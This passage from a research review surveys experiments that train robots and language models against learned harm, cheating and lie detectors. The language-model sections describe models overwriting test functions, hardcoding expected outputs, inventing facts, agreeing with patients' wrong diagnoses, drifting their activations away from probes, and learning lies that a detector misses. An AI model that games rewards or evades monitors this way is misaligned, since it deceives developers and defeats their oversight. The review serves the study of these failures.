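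The crashes supplied labels for a network that took in the last four camera images and a planned sequence of steering commands. For each step of the plan, it predicted the probability that the car would have crashed by then. At every step, a planner drew random sequences, picked the one with the lowest predicted risk, and carried out its first command, so there was no separate policy network and no policy gradient. The car always drove at the same speed, so it couldn't avoid crashes by standing still.

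Because the plan is an input, the correct prediction doesn't change as the car becomes a better driver, at least within the planning horizon. This avoids one weakness of using a harm predictor in the reward, where the correct output depends on the policy. A planner can still exploit the network's errors, because picking the sequence with the lowest predicted risk out of many tends to favor sequences whose risk the network underestimates.

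After four hours of training, the collision planner drove the car an average of 52.4 meters before crashing, compared with 7.2 meters for double Q-learning and 3.4 meters for a random policy. Double Q-learning trained only on data gathered by the collision planner, so it couldn't learn from crashes in its own driving. In simulation, the collision planner's final performance was 50% better than the closest earlier method's.

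In another simulated comparison, Kahn and colleagues came closer to testing a harm signal against an ordinary reward. They trained one network to predict collisions and another to predict the total future reward. The reward was 2 at each step without a collision and 0 at a collision, so both networks learned from the same information. The collision network still learned faster and led to better driving. They attribute this to the form of the training error, which gave the collision network a separate correction for each of 16 future steps but gave the reward network only one for the total.

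Three years later, *BADGR* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) extended the method to an outdoor robot. The robot gathered 42 hours of data by driving semi-randomly, and a program labeled the recordings afterward. A motion sensor registered bumpy ground, but the definition of a collision depended on the location. In town, any obstacle that a laser scanner (LIDAR) detected very close to the robot counted as a collision, to avoid damaging property. On grass, the scanner registered the grass itself as an obstacle, so the program counted a collision when the motion sensor's readings dropped suddenly, a sign that the robot was stuck.

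The network predicted collisions, bumps and the robot's position for a sequence of planned movements. A person still wrote the reward over these predictions, with one weight for progress toward the goal and another for smooth ground. If c is the predicted chance of collision and b the predicted bumpiness, the penalty for bumpiness is (1 − c)·b + c. A path certain to hit something gets the maximum penalty of 1 however smooth it is, and the penalty for heading away from the goal works the same way. This keeps the planner from choosing a path that ends in a crash because it is smoother or more direct.

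In town, BADGR reached its goal in all 25 runs, with an average bumpiness of 8.7. A hand-designed policy that used the laser scanner also succeeded in all 25, but with an average bumpiness of 13.3. Removing the bumpiness penalty from BADGR's reward raised its average to 15.0. This change required no new data, because the reward is a formula applied to the network's predictions. In policy-gradient training, changing the weight of a harm penalty usually means training the policy again. Off-road, the laser policy sometimes did not move because it was surrounded by grass, while BADGR had learned that it could drive through some tall grass.

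BADGR failed in every trial in an unfamiliar area, but succeeded in every trial after three more hours of driving there. Kahn and colleagues state two assumptions behind this kind of learning. The robot can learn only about events that it has experienced and that its sensors can measure, and those events must be acceptable. Both assumptions hold for a slow robot that bumps into a bush, but the second assumption fails for a robot that might hit a pedestrian.

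### Blocking actions instead of penalizing them

A penalty affects behavior only after the agent has done something harmful. Grbic and Risi instead trained a second network, the instinct network, to override the main policy near hazards. It outputs its own action, a_I, and a number m between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the policy's action, a_P, gets through:

final action = m·a_P + (1 − m)·a_I

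They first trained a policy to reach a goal in a simulator without hazards. They then froze the policy, added hazards and trained the instinct network to steer the agent around them. Finally, they froze the instinct network and combined it with an untrained policy that had to learn a new task. They trained both networks with PPO, and the simulator reported every collision.

In the new task, where agents had to press the right one of four buttons, the protected agent had a median of 608 collisions over about 64,500 training episodes. Two agents without an instinct network had many times more, even though all three received the same hand-written collision penalty. The protected agent moved more cautiously and earned slightly less task reward. The 608 collisions don't include those from training the instinct network itself, which took another 64,500 episodes. Grbic and Risi intend that stage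 for a simulator or another setting where mistakes do no harm.

The instinct network learned from a hand-engineered reward, (1 − 100h)·m·r·15, where h is 1 in a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and r is the progress toward the goal in that step. The paper doesn't mention that this formula gives a large reward for moving away from the goal inside a hazard, because the first factor is −99 and r is negative. With m = 1, retreating by 0.01 inside a hazard earns 14.85 points, while advancing by 0.01 on safe ground earns 0.15. The instinct network avoided hazards anyway, perhaps because the frozen policy rarely moved away from its goal. A reader can find this mistake in the formula, but a similar mistake in a learned reward would show up only in tests.

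In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) directly compared blocking harmful actions with penalizing them. They spent six months marking every morally relevant event in more than 400,000 lines of source code from 25 text adventure games of the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open door". They used these annotations to measure how much harm the agents did. The agents learned about harm from a separate classifier, a language model trained on everyday moral judgments, which scored each command as a sentence beginning with "I".

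The agents used Q-learning. In the penalty version, each flagged command reduced the reward by 0.5 points. In the blocking version, the program subtracted 10 from a flagged command's estimated value, which in practice ruled it out. Hendrycks and colleagues also ran both versions with the true annotations in place of the classifier. The table shows the average harm to others per episode, where each harmful act counts for 1 to 3 points depending on its severity.

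| Source of the harm signal | Penalty in the reward | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 2.15 | 1.90 |
| True annotations | 1.26 | 0.13 |

The score was 3.13 without any harm signal, so blocking with the classifier reduced harm by 39%, although one sentence in the paper gives 64%. Used as a penalty, the classifier achieved about half the reduction that perfect labels did (0.98 points versus 1.87). The classifier was weak, with 63.4% accuracy on a hard test set. It scored only the text of the command, so it could not tell whether "take lamp" was a theft.

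Even with perfect labels, 1.26 points of harm remained when Hendrycks and colleagues used the labels as a penalty, but almost none remained when they used them to block commands. This is probably because the penalty was small and the agent had to try an act before learning that it was penalized. Hendrycks and colleagues note that, in principle, a penalty has the advantage of taking an act's consequences into account. They also found that blocking worked better with a yes-or-no flag than with the classifier's raw probability. Subtracting the raw probability left more harm, 2.42 points, and led to less progress in the games.

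"What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?" concludes that agents can behave better without losing performance. But the agents had little performance to lose in these games, because they earned less than 4% of the available score with or without the classifier. Human experts who finished the games scored 14.12 for harm, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions on their routes were immoral. An agent that got that far would face a conflict between the score and the classifier much more often.

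### When the policy fools the classifier

Robotics researchers encountered classifier exploitation early, mostly with classifiers that recognize success. The usual design trains a classifier on images of the finished task, such as a book on a shelf, and rewards the robot with the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) write in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that a policy trained on a fixed classifier can learn to reach unfamiliar states that the classifier mistakes for success. They argue that preventing this would require examples of failure covering the entire state space, which no one can collect in advance.

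A year earlier, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) had proposed a remedy called VICE in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. The user supplies only examples of success. In each round, the policy collects new states, the classifier trains to tell them from the user's examples, and the policy then trains with the updated classifier's score as its reward. If the policy finds a strange state that the classifier mistakes for success, that state enters the next round's training data as a failure, and its score falls. Fu and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with a policy gradient, and report that VICE substantially outperformed training on a sparse reward, one given only at success. They credit the classifier's score, which gave the agent some guidance before it succeeded.

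To keep a car from crashing, a designer can reward each step with the logarithm of the probability that the car doesn't collide during that step. If each probability is conditional on the car having survived so far, the rewards along a route add up to the logarithm of the probability of surviving the whole route. For example, fifty steps that are each 99% safe add up to about −0.50, or a 60% chance of survival. The total therefore has a clear meaning, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, but the reward has no lower bound. If a faulty classifier gives one harmless step a one-in-a-million chance of being safe, that step lowers the total by 13.8.

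VICE was too slow for real robots because it needed millions of steps, and for camera images it typically needed around 50,000 examples of success. Singh and colleagues therefore had the program ask a person, at fixed intervals, whether the task was really done in the state with the highest success score since the last question. Asking about the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well. The policy exploits failures that the classifier scores as successes, and these are most likely to be among the highest-scoring states. With 25 to 75 answers per run and a more data-efficient actor-critic method, real robots learned to push a mug onto a coaster, shelve a book and drape a cloth in one to four hours.

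Retraining the classifier on the policy's own states has since become a common option in robot learning. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that combines VICE with an actor-critic method on physical robots, and *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, lists VICE as a defense against states that fool the classifier. However, according to *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), telling the robot's early attempts from the goal images is easier than performing the task. The classifier can then become so accurate that it scores nearly every attempt as a failure, which gives the robot no guidance. Designers therefore have to limit its accuracy.

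These remedies are harder to apply to a harm detector, because a policy exploits it through missed harm instead of false successes. Success is rare early in training, so a person can look for false successes by checking the few states with the highest scores. Missed harm gets a low score, as do nearly all the states a safe policy visits. Suppose a policy visits 100,000 states, and the detector flags 1,000 of them and misses 50 harmful ones. A person who checks 75 random unflagged states has only about a 4% chance of finding any of the 50.

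VICE can't be applied directly to harm prediction either. Labeling all of the policy's states safe would remove the penalty. Labeling them all harmful and comparing them with examples of safe behavior could work, but it would reward the policy for resembling the examples, which is closer to imitation than to avoiding a particular harm.

### Learned rewards in imagined environments

Recent work on robot learning often starts from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. VLA-RL (2025) uses PPO to train such a model on scores from a learned model that estimates task progress. Other systems also replace the environment with a *world model*, a video generator that predicts what the robot's camera will show after each movement. Training this way can't break anything, but the policy can exploit errors in the video, such as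 an object jumping into the gripper by itself.

In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for errors in generated video. To get labels, they had the video generator predict the results of recorded movements, then compared its frames with the real recordings using four automatic measures of depth, motion, visual similarity and image quality. The detector learned to estimate the combined error, H, from the generated video, the movements, the current camera image and the first image of the attempt. It doesn't need a real recording of what happens next, because none exists when the policy tries something new. H measures how unrealistic the video is rather than physical harm, but it enters the training update in much the same way as a harm signal would.

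Chen and colleagues multiply the reward instead of subtracting a penalty:

R̂ = (1 − αH)·R

R is the score from a separate learned model of task success, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α and H are between 0 and 1, an unreliable success receives less reward than a reliable one but never less than a failure. The robot therefore can't improve its return by doing nothing, as it can with a subtracted penalty. But multiplication would do little to deter real harm, since a harmful success would still receive more reward than giving up.

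The policy was trained with GRPO. If every attempt in a group succeeds equally, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels α, as it canceled the coefficient in Wang's experiments, so even small differences in H produce advantages of the usual size. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this case.

HaWMPO succeeded 63.7% of the time on average across three sets of simulated household tasks, compared with 48.7% for the starting policy and 60.9% for the same training without the error detector. The detector raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on one set and from 49.6% to 52.2% on another, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on the third. Raising the detector's strength, α, from 0.3 to 1 brought success on the third set up to 66.2%, so the best strength depended on the task.

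Chen and colleagues also checked the detector against human judgments of 50 video clips. The detector scored a randomly chosen flawed clip above a randomly chosen good one about 94% of the time, but the clips weren't chosen by a policy trained to exploit it. They kept both the detector and the video generator fixed during training, leaving out a feature of WoVR, the system they built on, that updates the generator along with the policy. On a real humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the starting policy in 27, differences small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

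### How far the comparisons go

Richardson's thesis did not compare a policy trained on a learned harm signal with one trained by the same policy-gradient method on a hand-engineered signal, and none of these experiments makes that comparison either.

| Experiment | Learner | Where the harm happened | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic Fear | Q-learning | Games | No harm signal |
| Collision planner (2017) | Planning | Simulator and real car | Q-learning and a random policy |
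| BADGR | Planning | Real robot | A hand-designed laser policy |
| Gentle hand | Actor-critic | Simulator and real hand | Hand-written penalty with and without a learned bonus |
| Instinct network | PPO | Simulator | Hand-written penalty without blocking |
| Fear conditioning | PPO | Simulator | No harm signal |
| Jiminy Cricket | Q-learning | Text games | The same penalty with true labels |
| HaWMPO | GRPO | None (the detector scores video errors) | The same training without the detector |

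Jiminy Cricket comes closest to a controlled comparison of a learned harm predictor with a hand-written penalty, because two of its runs differ only in the source of the labels. But the true labels came from six months of annotation, not from a formula that a designer could have written for a new task. The results for BADGR favor a learned model over a hand-designed rule, at least for telling passable grass from obstacles, but BADGR used the model for planning and did not train a policy against it.

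Like Richardson, these researchers generally report how much harm the agents did, but not whether the detector caught a smaller share of it by the end of training, although they could check this in a simulator. Simulated harm is also unusually easy to label. A game records every lost life correctly, whereas a real robot's sensors can miss a scratch or register a pothole as a crash.

Real robots would give more convincing evidence, but serious harm should be rare in any system worth testing, and it takes many trials to measure how often a rare event happens. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs with each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new harm signal cuts the crash rate from 2% to 1%.

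## Experiments that penalize language models when a detector fires

Experiments with language models can test whether a detector becomes less accurate while a policy trains against it, a question the robot experiments mostly left open. A single training run can produce about 100,000 responses. If the task has a known loophole, a program can label every response, and researchers can compare those labels with the detector's verdicts throughout training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) did this for reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

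### Three tasks with known loopholes

Wong and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three tasks. The model discovered each loophole during ordinary training, without instructions or examples that encouraged it to do so.

- **Coding.** A response to a programming problem earns 0.5 points if the code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. But the response can overwrite the function that runs the tests, and so pass without solving the problem.
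- **Medical chat.** Each patient's question ends with a suggested diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that matches a physician's earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5.
- **Biography.** A paragraph about a famous person earns points for the number of factual claims, the share that are true, and the quality of the writing. The number of claims counts double, and the model learns to invent facts.

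A correct solution to a coding problem earns exactly as much as a successful hack, so hacking pays only because the problems are hard.

The probe was trained on outside data on deception, flattery or made-up facts, depending on the task. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, whose prompt described the task and reward hacking in general but not the loophole. Wong and colleagues aimed for a 5% false positive rate with each. On a test set of coding responses, the probe caught 51% of hacks and flagged about 10% of the other responses, while the judge caught 67% and flagged 3.5%.

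The experiments used ten random seeds for each setup, which change the order of the training problems. The model wrote no reasoning before its answers, so the results don't cover detectors that read a chain of thought.

### A simple penalty and random errors

The simplest intervention in the coding task subtracts 3 points from every flagged response, the same amount a response earns for passing the tests. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, whether the detector was the judge or the probe. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the original model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

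To find out how much accuracy mattered, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and improved performance at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. A policy can't learn to trigger random errors, as the theory of imperfect verifiers also predicts.

Wong and colleagues explain the results of the simulated detectors by comparing the average reward for hacking with the average reward for an honest attempt. The model solves about 35% of the problems at the point where hacking takes off. With the 90% detector, the rewards are

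hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

A successful hack earns the full 3.5 points but loses 3 points 90% of the time, which leaves 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and an average of 1.05 for passing the tests, and loses an average of 0.3 to false alarms, which leaves 1.25. The honest attempt therefore earns more on average, as the deterrence inequality predicts for a penalty of this size.

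By the same arithmetic, a penalty of 3 was too small to deter hacking with either real detector, even before training made them worse. At the judge's initial error rates, hacking earns about 1.48 and trying about 1.45. At the probe's, hacking earns 1.97 and trying 1.26. The judge catches only 67% of hacks, whereas the 90% simulated detector catches 90%. The judge's overall accuracy of 86% obscures this difference because it also reflects a low false positive rate.

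The 70% simulated detector is better evidence that the pattern of errors matters. With that detector, hacking earns 1.4 and trying earns 0.65, a larger advantage for hacking than with the judge. Yet runs with it went at least as well as those with the real detectors.

Training also reduced the judge's accuracy, by 43% in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the training, fell by 30–34% on the same runs. A developer who checks a trained model with a second judge may therefore miss much of what the first judge missed.

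### How much of the reward depends on the detector

A designer can strengthen a penalty by increasing its weight or by flagging more responses. Wong and colleagues combine these choices in a measure they call monitor reward dominance:

dominance = average of |penalty| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for passing|)

They take the average over the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerges. Suppose responses earn an average of 1.1 points from the task, and the detector flags 5% of them for a penalty of 3. The average penalty is then 0.15, and the dominance is 0.15/1.1, or about 0.14. Doubling either the penalty or the share of flagged responses doubles the dominance. Since hacks are still rare, most flags are false alarms, so dominance largely measures how much the detector's mistakes affect the reward.

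Higher dominance was associated with less reward hacking, with a correlation of −0.65. When the penalty was small or the detector flagged few responses, the model learned to hack anyway. Hacking still earned a high reward despite an occasional penalty, so the model didn't have to evade the detector first.

But higher dominance also went with more evasion of the probes. To measure evasion, Wong and colleagues ran the same responses through the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores. A lower score on the trained model's activations means that training has changed the internal signals the probe relies on. They call this difference *representation drift*, and a more negative drift means more evasion. The correlation between drift and dominance was only −0.24, so dominance predicts evasion much less well than it predicts hacking.

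The form of the penalty also matters. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each flagged response. A proportional penalty subtracts the detector's score times a weight, so it lowers the reward for nearly every response. When Wong and colleagues set the weight of a proportional penalty to twice the reward for passing the tests, 40% of runs collapsed, with the models writing responses that avoided the penalty but solved nothing.

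GRPO makes this kind of collapse easier. Suppose all 16 responses to a hard problem compile but fail the tests. If the detector flags none of them, the model learns nothing from the problem under a thresholded penalty. Under a proportional penalty, the responses' rewards differ only because of the detector's score. GRPO magnifies even small differences, as it did in Wang's experiments, so training on that problem only teaches the model to lower the score. Only 12 of the study's 670 runs collapsed, and two of those had a different cause.

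A run can also look successful while the detector is getting worse. In one run with a low probe threshold, the model never started hacking, and the share of responses the probe flagged fell from about 60% to almost zero. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. The flags during training had all been false alarms, and by learning to avoid them, the model had also made real hacks harder to detect.

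### Penalizing flagged responses or dropping them

Instead of penalizing a flagged response, the training program can drop it from the policy update. The difference is easiest to see in a group of four coding responses. One is a flagged hack that earns 3.5, one is a correct solution that also earns 3.5, and two are failed attempts that earn 0.5 each. GRPO gives them these advantages:

| Response | No intervention | Penalty of 3 | Hack dropped |
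|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hack | +0.87 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Correct solution | +0.87 | +1.50 | +1.15 |
| Each failed attempt | −0.87 | −0.50 | −0.58 |

If the detector misses the hack, the hack's advantage is +0.87 whichever method the designer chose. A penalty can outweigh these misses because it makes the hack less likely each time the detector catches it. With a penalty, the hack's average advantage in this group is negative if recall is above about 63%. Dropping the caught hacks only stops them from making the hack more likely, so the average advantage remains positive at any recall below 100%.

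One benefit of dropping flagged responses is that the model never receives a lower reward for a higher detector score. In Wong and colleagues' coding runs, dropping responses flagged by a probe eliminated representation drift, but some models still learned hacks that the probe had been unable to detect from the start. Dropping responses flagged by judges brought no benefit.

Even dropping every response that the true labels marked as a hack failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it successfully overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Responses that overwrote the tests but had a correct solution stayed in the training data with their full reward, so the model still learned to overwrite the tests. Dropping responses can therefore work better with a detector that flags somewhat too much than with one that exactly matches a narrow definition of the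 harm.

### Stronger judges, easier problems and combined changes

More capable judges remained more reliable during training, although their accuracy beforehand didn't predict this. On the test set of coding responses, GLM 5.1 was 85.2% accurate and Qwen3 235B was 85.7% accurate. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

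Better training data also helped the probes. Wong and colleagues trained one probe on responses from three unmonitored runs in the coding task itself. When they repeated the runs with the probe as a penalty, none of them hacked and there was no drift. The probe also suppressed hacking with new seeds, but drift returned to about the same level as with the ordinary probe. Eliminating drift thus seems to require data from an earlier copy of the same run, which would usually cost too much for a large model.

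Easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. Every unmonitored run ended in hacking on the standard set, where the original model solved 20% of problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where it solved 49%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. Doubling the length of those runs made little difference, so easier problems seem to do more than delay hacking.

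The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If a hack is the only one of 16 responses to pass the tests, its advantage is +3.75. If seven honest solutions also pass, each passing response gets an advantage of about +0.97. Training then still reinforces the hack, but less strongly, and it makes the honest solutions more likely too.

Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or dropped the responses that a probe flagged. In medical chat, the rate of reward hacking was 22.4 percentage points lower with the probe and 23.2 lower with the judge than in unmonitored training. Both reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole. The probe version lost 1.2 points of performance, and the judge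 version lost none.

The probe achieved this with a very high false positive rate. At its original threshold, it caught 18% of the hacks in a test set and flagged 10% of the other responses. At the new threshold, it caught 75% of the hacks and flagged 48% of the other responses. That rate is tolerable when the program only drops the flagged responses, but a large penalty on nearly half of all honest responses could easily teach the model something other than avoiding hacks.

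The probe worked much less well on biographies. With all the changes, it reduced hacking by only 9 points, whereas the improved judge reduced it by 86.2 points. The probe's recall was 68% on test data but only about 30% on the hacks that emerged during training. Dropping flagged responses and using easier subjects made its results slightly worse.

Suppressing the hack also didn't fully restore the intended behavior. A fact-checking model confirmed 32% of the claims in the biographies after training with the improved judge, compared with 11% after unmonitored training and 49% after training with a reward that had no loophole.

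### A detector that ranks cheating below honest work

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems and penalized it with several kinds of detector. The model earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the detector's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. The model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code. A second, hidden set of tests helped the researchers tell cheating from honest solutions.

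Their main detector reads the model's activations while it writes code. Its effect depended strongly on λ. In one series of runs, cheating made up 82% of passing solutions without a penalty, 81% with λ = 0.5, 30% with λ = 1 and 3% with λ = 10. Some training problems in this series had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. With λ = 0.5, the detector worked, giving cheating solutions an average score of 0.88, but the penalty was too small. A cheating solution still received a reward of about 0.56, compared with about −0.08 for a failed attempt. With longer training, cheating rose to 95% at λ = 0.5 but fell to zero at λ = 1.

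A simpler detector counted words and pairs of words in the finished code. It was accurate at first, but training against it at λ = 10 eventually brought the cheating back. Between steps 121 and 240, 46% of passing solutions in training were cheats, compared with 1.5% under the activation-based penalty. The text detector's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating solution scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. At an AUC of 0.14, the honest solution scores higher about 86% of the time, so the detector still distinguishes the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. A penalty based on its score then tends to be larger for honest solutions, which makes training favor cheating more than it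 would with no detector.

A detector's AUC can be low late in training even when the penalty works, because the penalty removes the cheats that the detector catches and leaves the few with low scores. If a detector deterred 99 of every 100 cheats, its AUC on the remaining one could be close to zero. The high cheating rate rules out that explanation here. The problem was also concentrated in a few runs, so the exact AUC is uncertain.

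Whether a detector is safe to train against seems to depend more on which features it uses than on whether they come from text or activations. Jiang and colleagues also tried a penalty based on 22 features of the finished files, such as whether the expected outputs appear in the code. The detector's AUC stayed at 0.98, and only 1.2% of passing solutions were cheats when they continued the runs to step 240.

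Penalties from another activation-based detector suppressed both cheating and honest work. The detector read the model's activations while the model processed a fixed "Yes" to a question about whether it had responded truthfully. With λ = 10, honest passing solutions late in the first 120 steps lost about 2 points on average, more than the 1 point they earned for passing. The average detector score for these solutions was 0.2, which a threshold of 0.5 would have ignored. After 360 steps, the models submitted no solution in 90% of attempts. When Jiang and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on more complete labels, this decline did not occur.

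Their labels count an attempt to cheat even if it fails. On problems where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognizing all attempts, while detectors trained on attempts reached 0.96 or higher. The detectors trained on successes had learned to classify failed cheating as harmless. Wong and colleagues' labels had a similar gap when they dropped hacks but kept other responses that tampered with the tests.

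The activation-based detector's success seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' results, where most runs penalized by a probe ended in hacking. One difference is that Jiang and colleagues trained their detector on 133,009 attempts by the same model at the same kind of task, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their standard probe on unrelated examples of deception. The probe they trained on coding responses did much better.

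The activation-based detector was also tested over far less training. A 120-step run by Jiang and colleagues used 960 attempts at a problem, and their longest runs used 2,880, while a coding run by Wong and colleagues used 102,400 responses. The activation-based detector still worked on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, where it reduced cheating from 95.9% of passing solutions to 4.0%, but those runs also lasted only 120 steps.

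### When penalties favor undetected cheating

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allow three kinds of cheating. Their detector, a fixed rule, flags every case of one kind and none of the other two. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on examples that included cheating, so that it cheated in 4.7% of its responses at the start.

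Without an intervention, most responses eventually used the detectable kind of cheating. A penalty eliminated that kind, but the model used an undetectable kind in about 26% of its responses, up from less than 2%. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the deterrence inequality predicts for a harm the detector never catches.

A developer would have trouble noticing this. Ward and colleagues ranked the models by visible reward minus twice the rate of detected cheating, both of which a developer could observe. Among the models not trained with their own method, the highest-ranked was trained with the penalty and cheated in 28% of its responses.

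In six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, penalizing flagged responses and dropping them both left high rates of cheating, almost all of it undetectable.

Their alternative uses the detector to decide which weights to train, without changing the reward. They call it GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), and it has four steps:

1. Freeze the model's original weights and add two small groups of new neurons to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
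2. Generate responses with both adapters switched on.
3. If the detector flags a response, update only the forget adapter, at twice the usual strength. Otherwise, update both adapters.
4. After training, remove the forget adapter.

In the puzzle experiment, Ward and colleagues also trained the model with only the retain adapter on separate programming problems that had no loophole, so that the model would keep working well with that adapter alone.

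During training, the full model cheated in up to 38% of its responses. After the researchers removed the forget adapter, the model cheated in 1.6% of its responses, less than at the start of training, and its solve rate on the puzzles was roughly 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When they instead updated both adapters on every response and removed one at the end, the model cheated in about 22% of its responses, so the improvement depended on the detector's flags.

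Flags for one kind of cheating probably prevented the others in this experiment because the full model kept its detectable way of cheating. Detectable cheating already earned full reward, so undetectable cheating could not earn more and never spread. A penalty removes the detectable option and makes undetectable cheating the easiest way left to earn the reward. Ward and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms, in which the forget adapter may absorb part of what the model learns from undetected cheating or reduce the size of the resulting updates, but they describe their evidence for both as limited.

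In the toy tasks, GRAFT also led to less cheating than a penalty did when the detector caught only 50%, 25% or 10% of the detectable cases. But it often did worse on the task itself. If the full model learns to cheat every time, it produces no honest successes for the retain adapter to learn from. In one toy task, switching which kind of cheating the detector could flag left the final model cheating about 60% of the time.

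Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, adds an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behavior, then removes it. Models trained this way cheated more than models trained with GRAFT when every puzzle had a loophole, but cheated at a similar rate when only half did.

Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which a penalty would push the model toward undetected cheating, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the model gave single responses, and the detectors were simple rules rather than judges.

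All three studies used small models for reinforcement learning, with at most 14 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues expect that larger ones may behave in more sophisticated ways during training. The researchers also knew the loopholes in advance. Jiang and colleagues even used prompts that permitted shortcuts, because without that permission the model took them in only 0.9% of attempts when it couldn't edit the tests. A developer who doesn't know the loophole can't label every response as cheating or not, and so can't easily tell whether a policy has stopped cheating or the detector has stopped catching it.

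## Experiments that reward language models with harm, honesty and accuracy scores

Labels are also hard to get when the goal is honesty, because someone has to check a model's claims against the facts. Having an expert check every response costs too much, and a plausible lie can fool a cheaper reviewer. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a compromise in which a lie detector selects responses for expert review. Training could then teach the model to tell lies that the detector misses.

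### A lie detector in the labeling step

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

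The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and had five steps:

1. Train a probe on 5% of the conversations to recognize deceptive answers from the model's activations.
2. Run the probe on the remaining conversations and assign each answer a reward: 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.
3. Mark one answer in each pair as preferred, at random but with odds that depend on the difference in reward.
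4. Fine-tune the model on the preferred answers, and train a reward model on the preferences.
5. Train the fine-tuned model with GRPO to raise the reward model's score, with a KL penalty for moving away from its starting point.

The rewards simulate a cheap reviewer, who prefers a convincing lie to the truth, and an expert, who sees only flagged answers and prefers the truth. Under the standard preference formula, an undetected lie beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it about 12% of the time. The paper incorrectly gives the second figure as 5%.

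During reinforcement learning, the reward model gives one score to each whole response from the policy. The detector is not used in steps 4 and 5, so it affects these responses only through what the reward model has learned from the preferences.

### Lying pays, but only for a skilled liar

An undetected lie earns 2 and the truth earns 1, so the best policy under these numbers is to tell lies that the detector misses. Higher recall doesn't change this unless the detector catches every lie the model could tell. But recall does matter to a policy that can't tell which lies will get through. If the detector's recall is q, such a policy earns on average

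2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

for each lie. This is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever q is above one third. At 80% recall, a careless lie earns −0.4 on average, while a lie that reliably escapes the detector still earns 2. Whether the model ends up honest therefore depends on whether training finds the lies that escape.

When the detector was weak, the model learned to evade it. In one run, the detector had a recall of 57%, and 93% of the trained model's responses were lies, nearly all of which scored below the detector's threshold. Lies told without regard to the detector would have earned only 0.29 points on average, so the model must have learned which lies the detector would miss. When recall was below about 70%, GRPO generally produced models that lied in most of their responses, in some cases more than 85%. With a recall of 95%, only 8% of responses were lies. The original Llama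 model lied in about 22% of its responses, so training with the strong detector made it more honest.

One reason is that the reward model had trouble learning about rare lies. If the data contain 60,000 lies, a detector with 95% recall misses only 3,000, which get a reward of 2. Cundy and Gleave measured this with a second reward model, which they trained directly on the rewards instead of the preferences. It recognized about 70% of undetected lies when the detector's recall was about 60%, but only 35% when recall was 88%, and almost none when recall was close to 100%. Training with this reward model also led to more lying than training with the ordinary one at the same detector recall. So the honest models were honest partly because their reward models had failed to learn the simulated reviewers' preferences.

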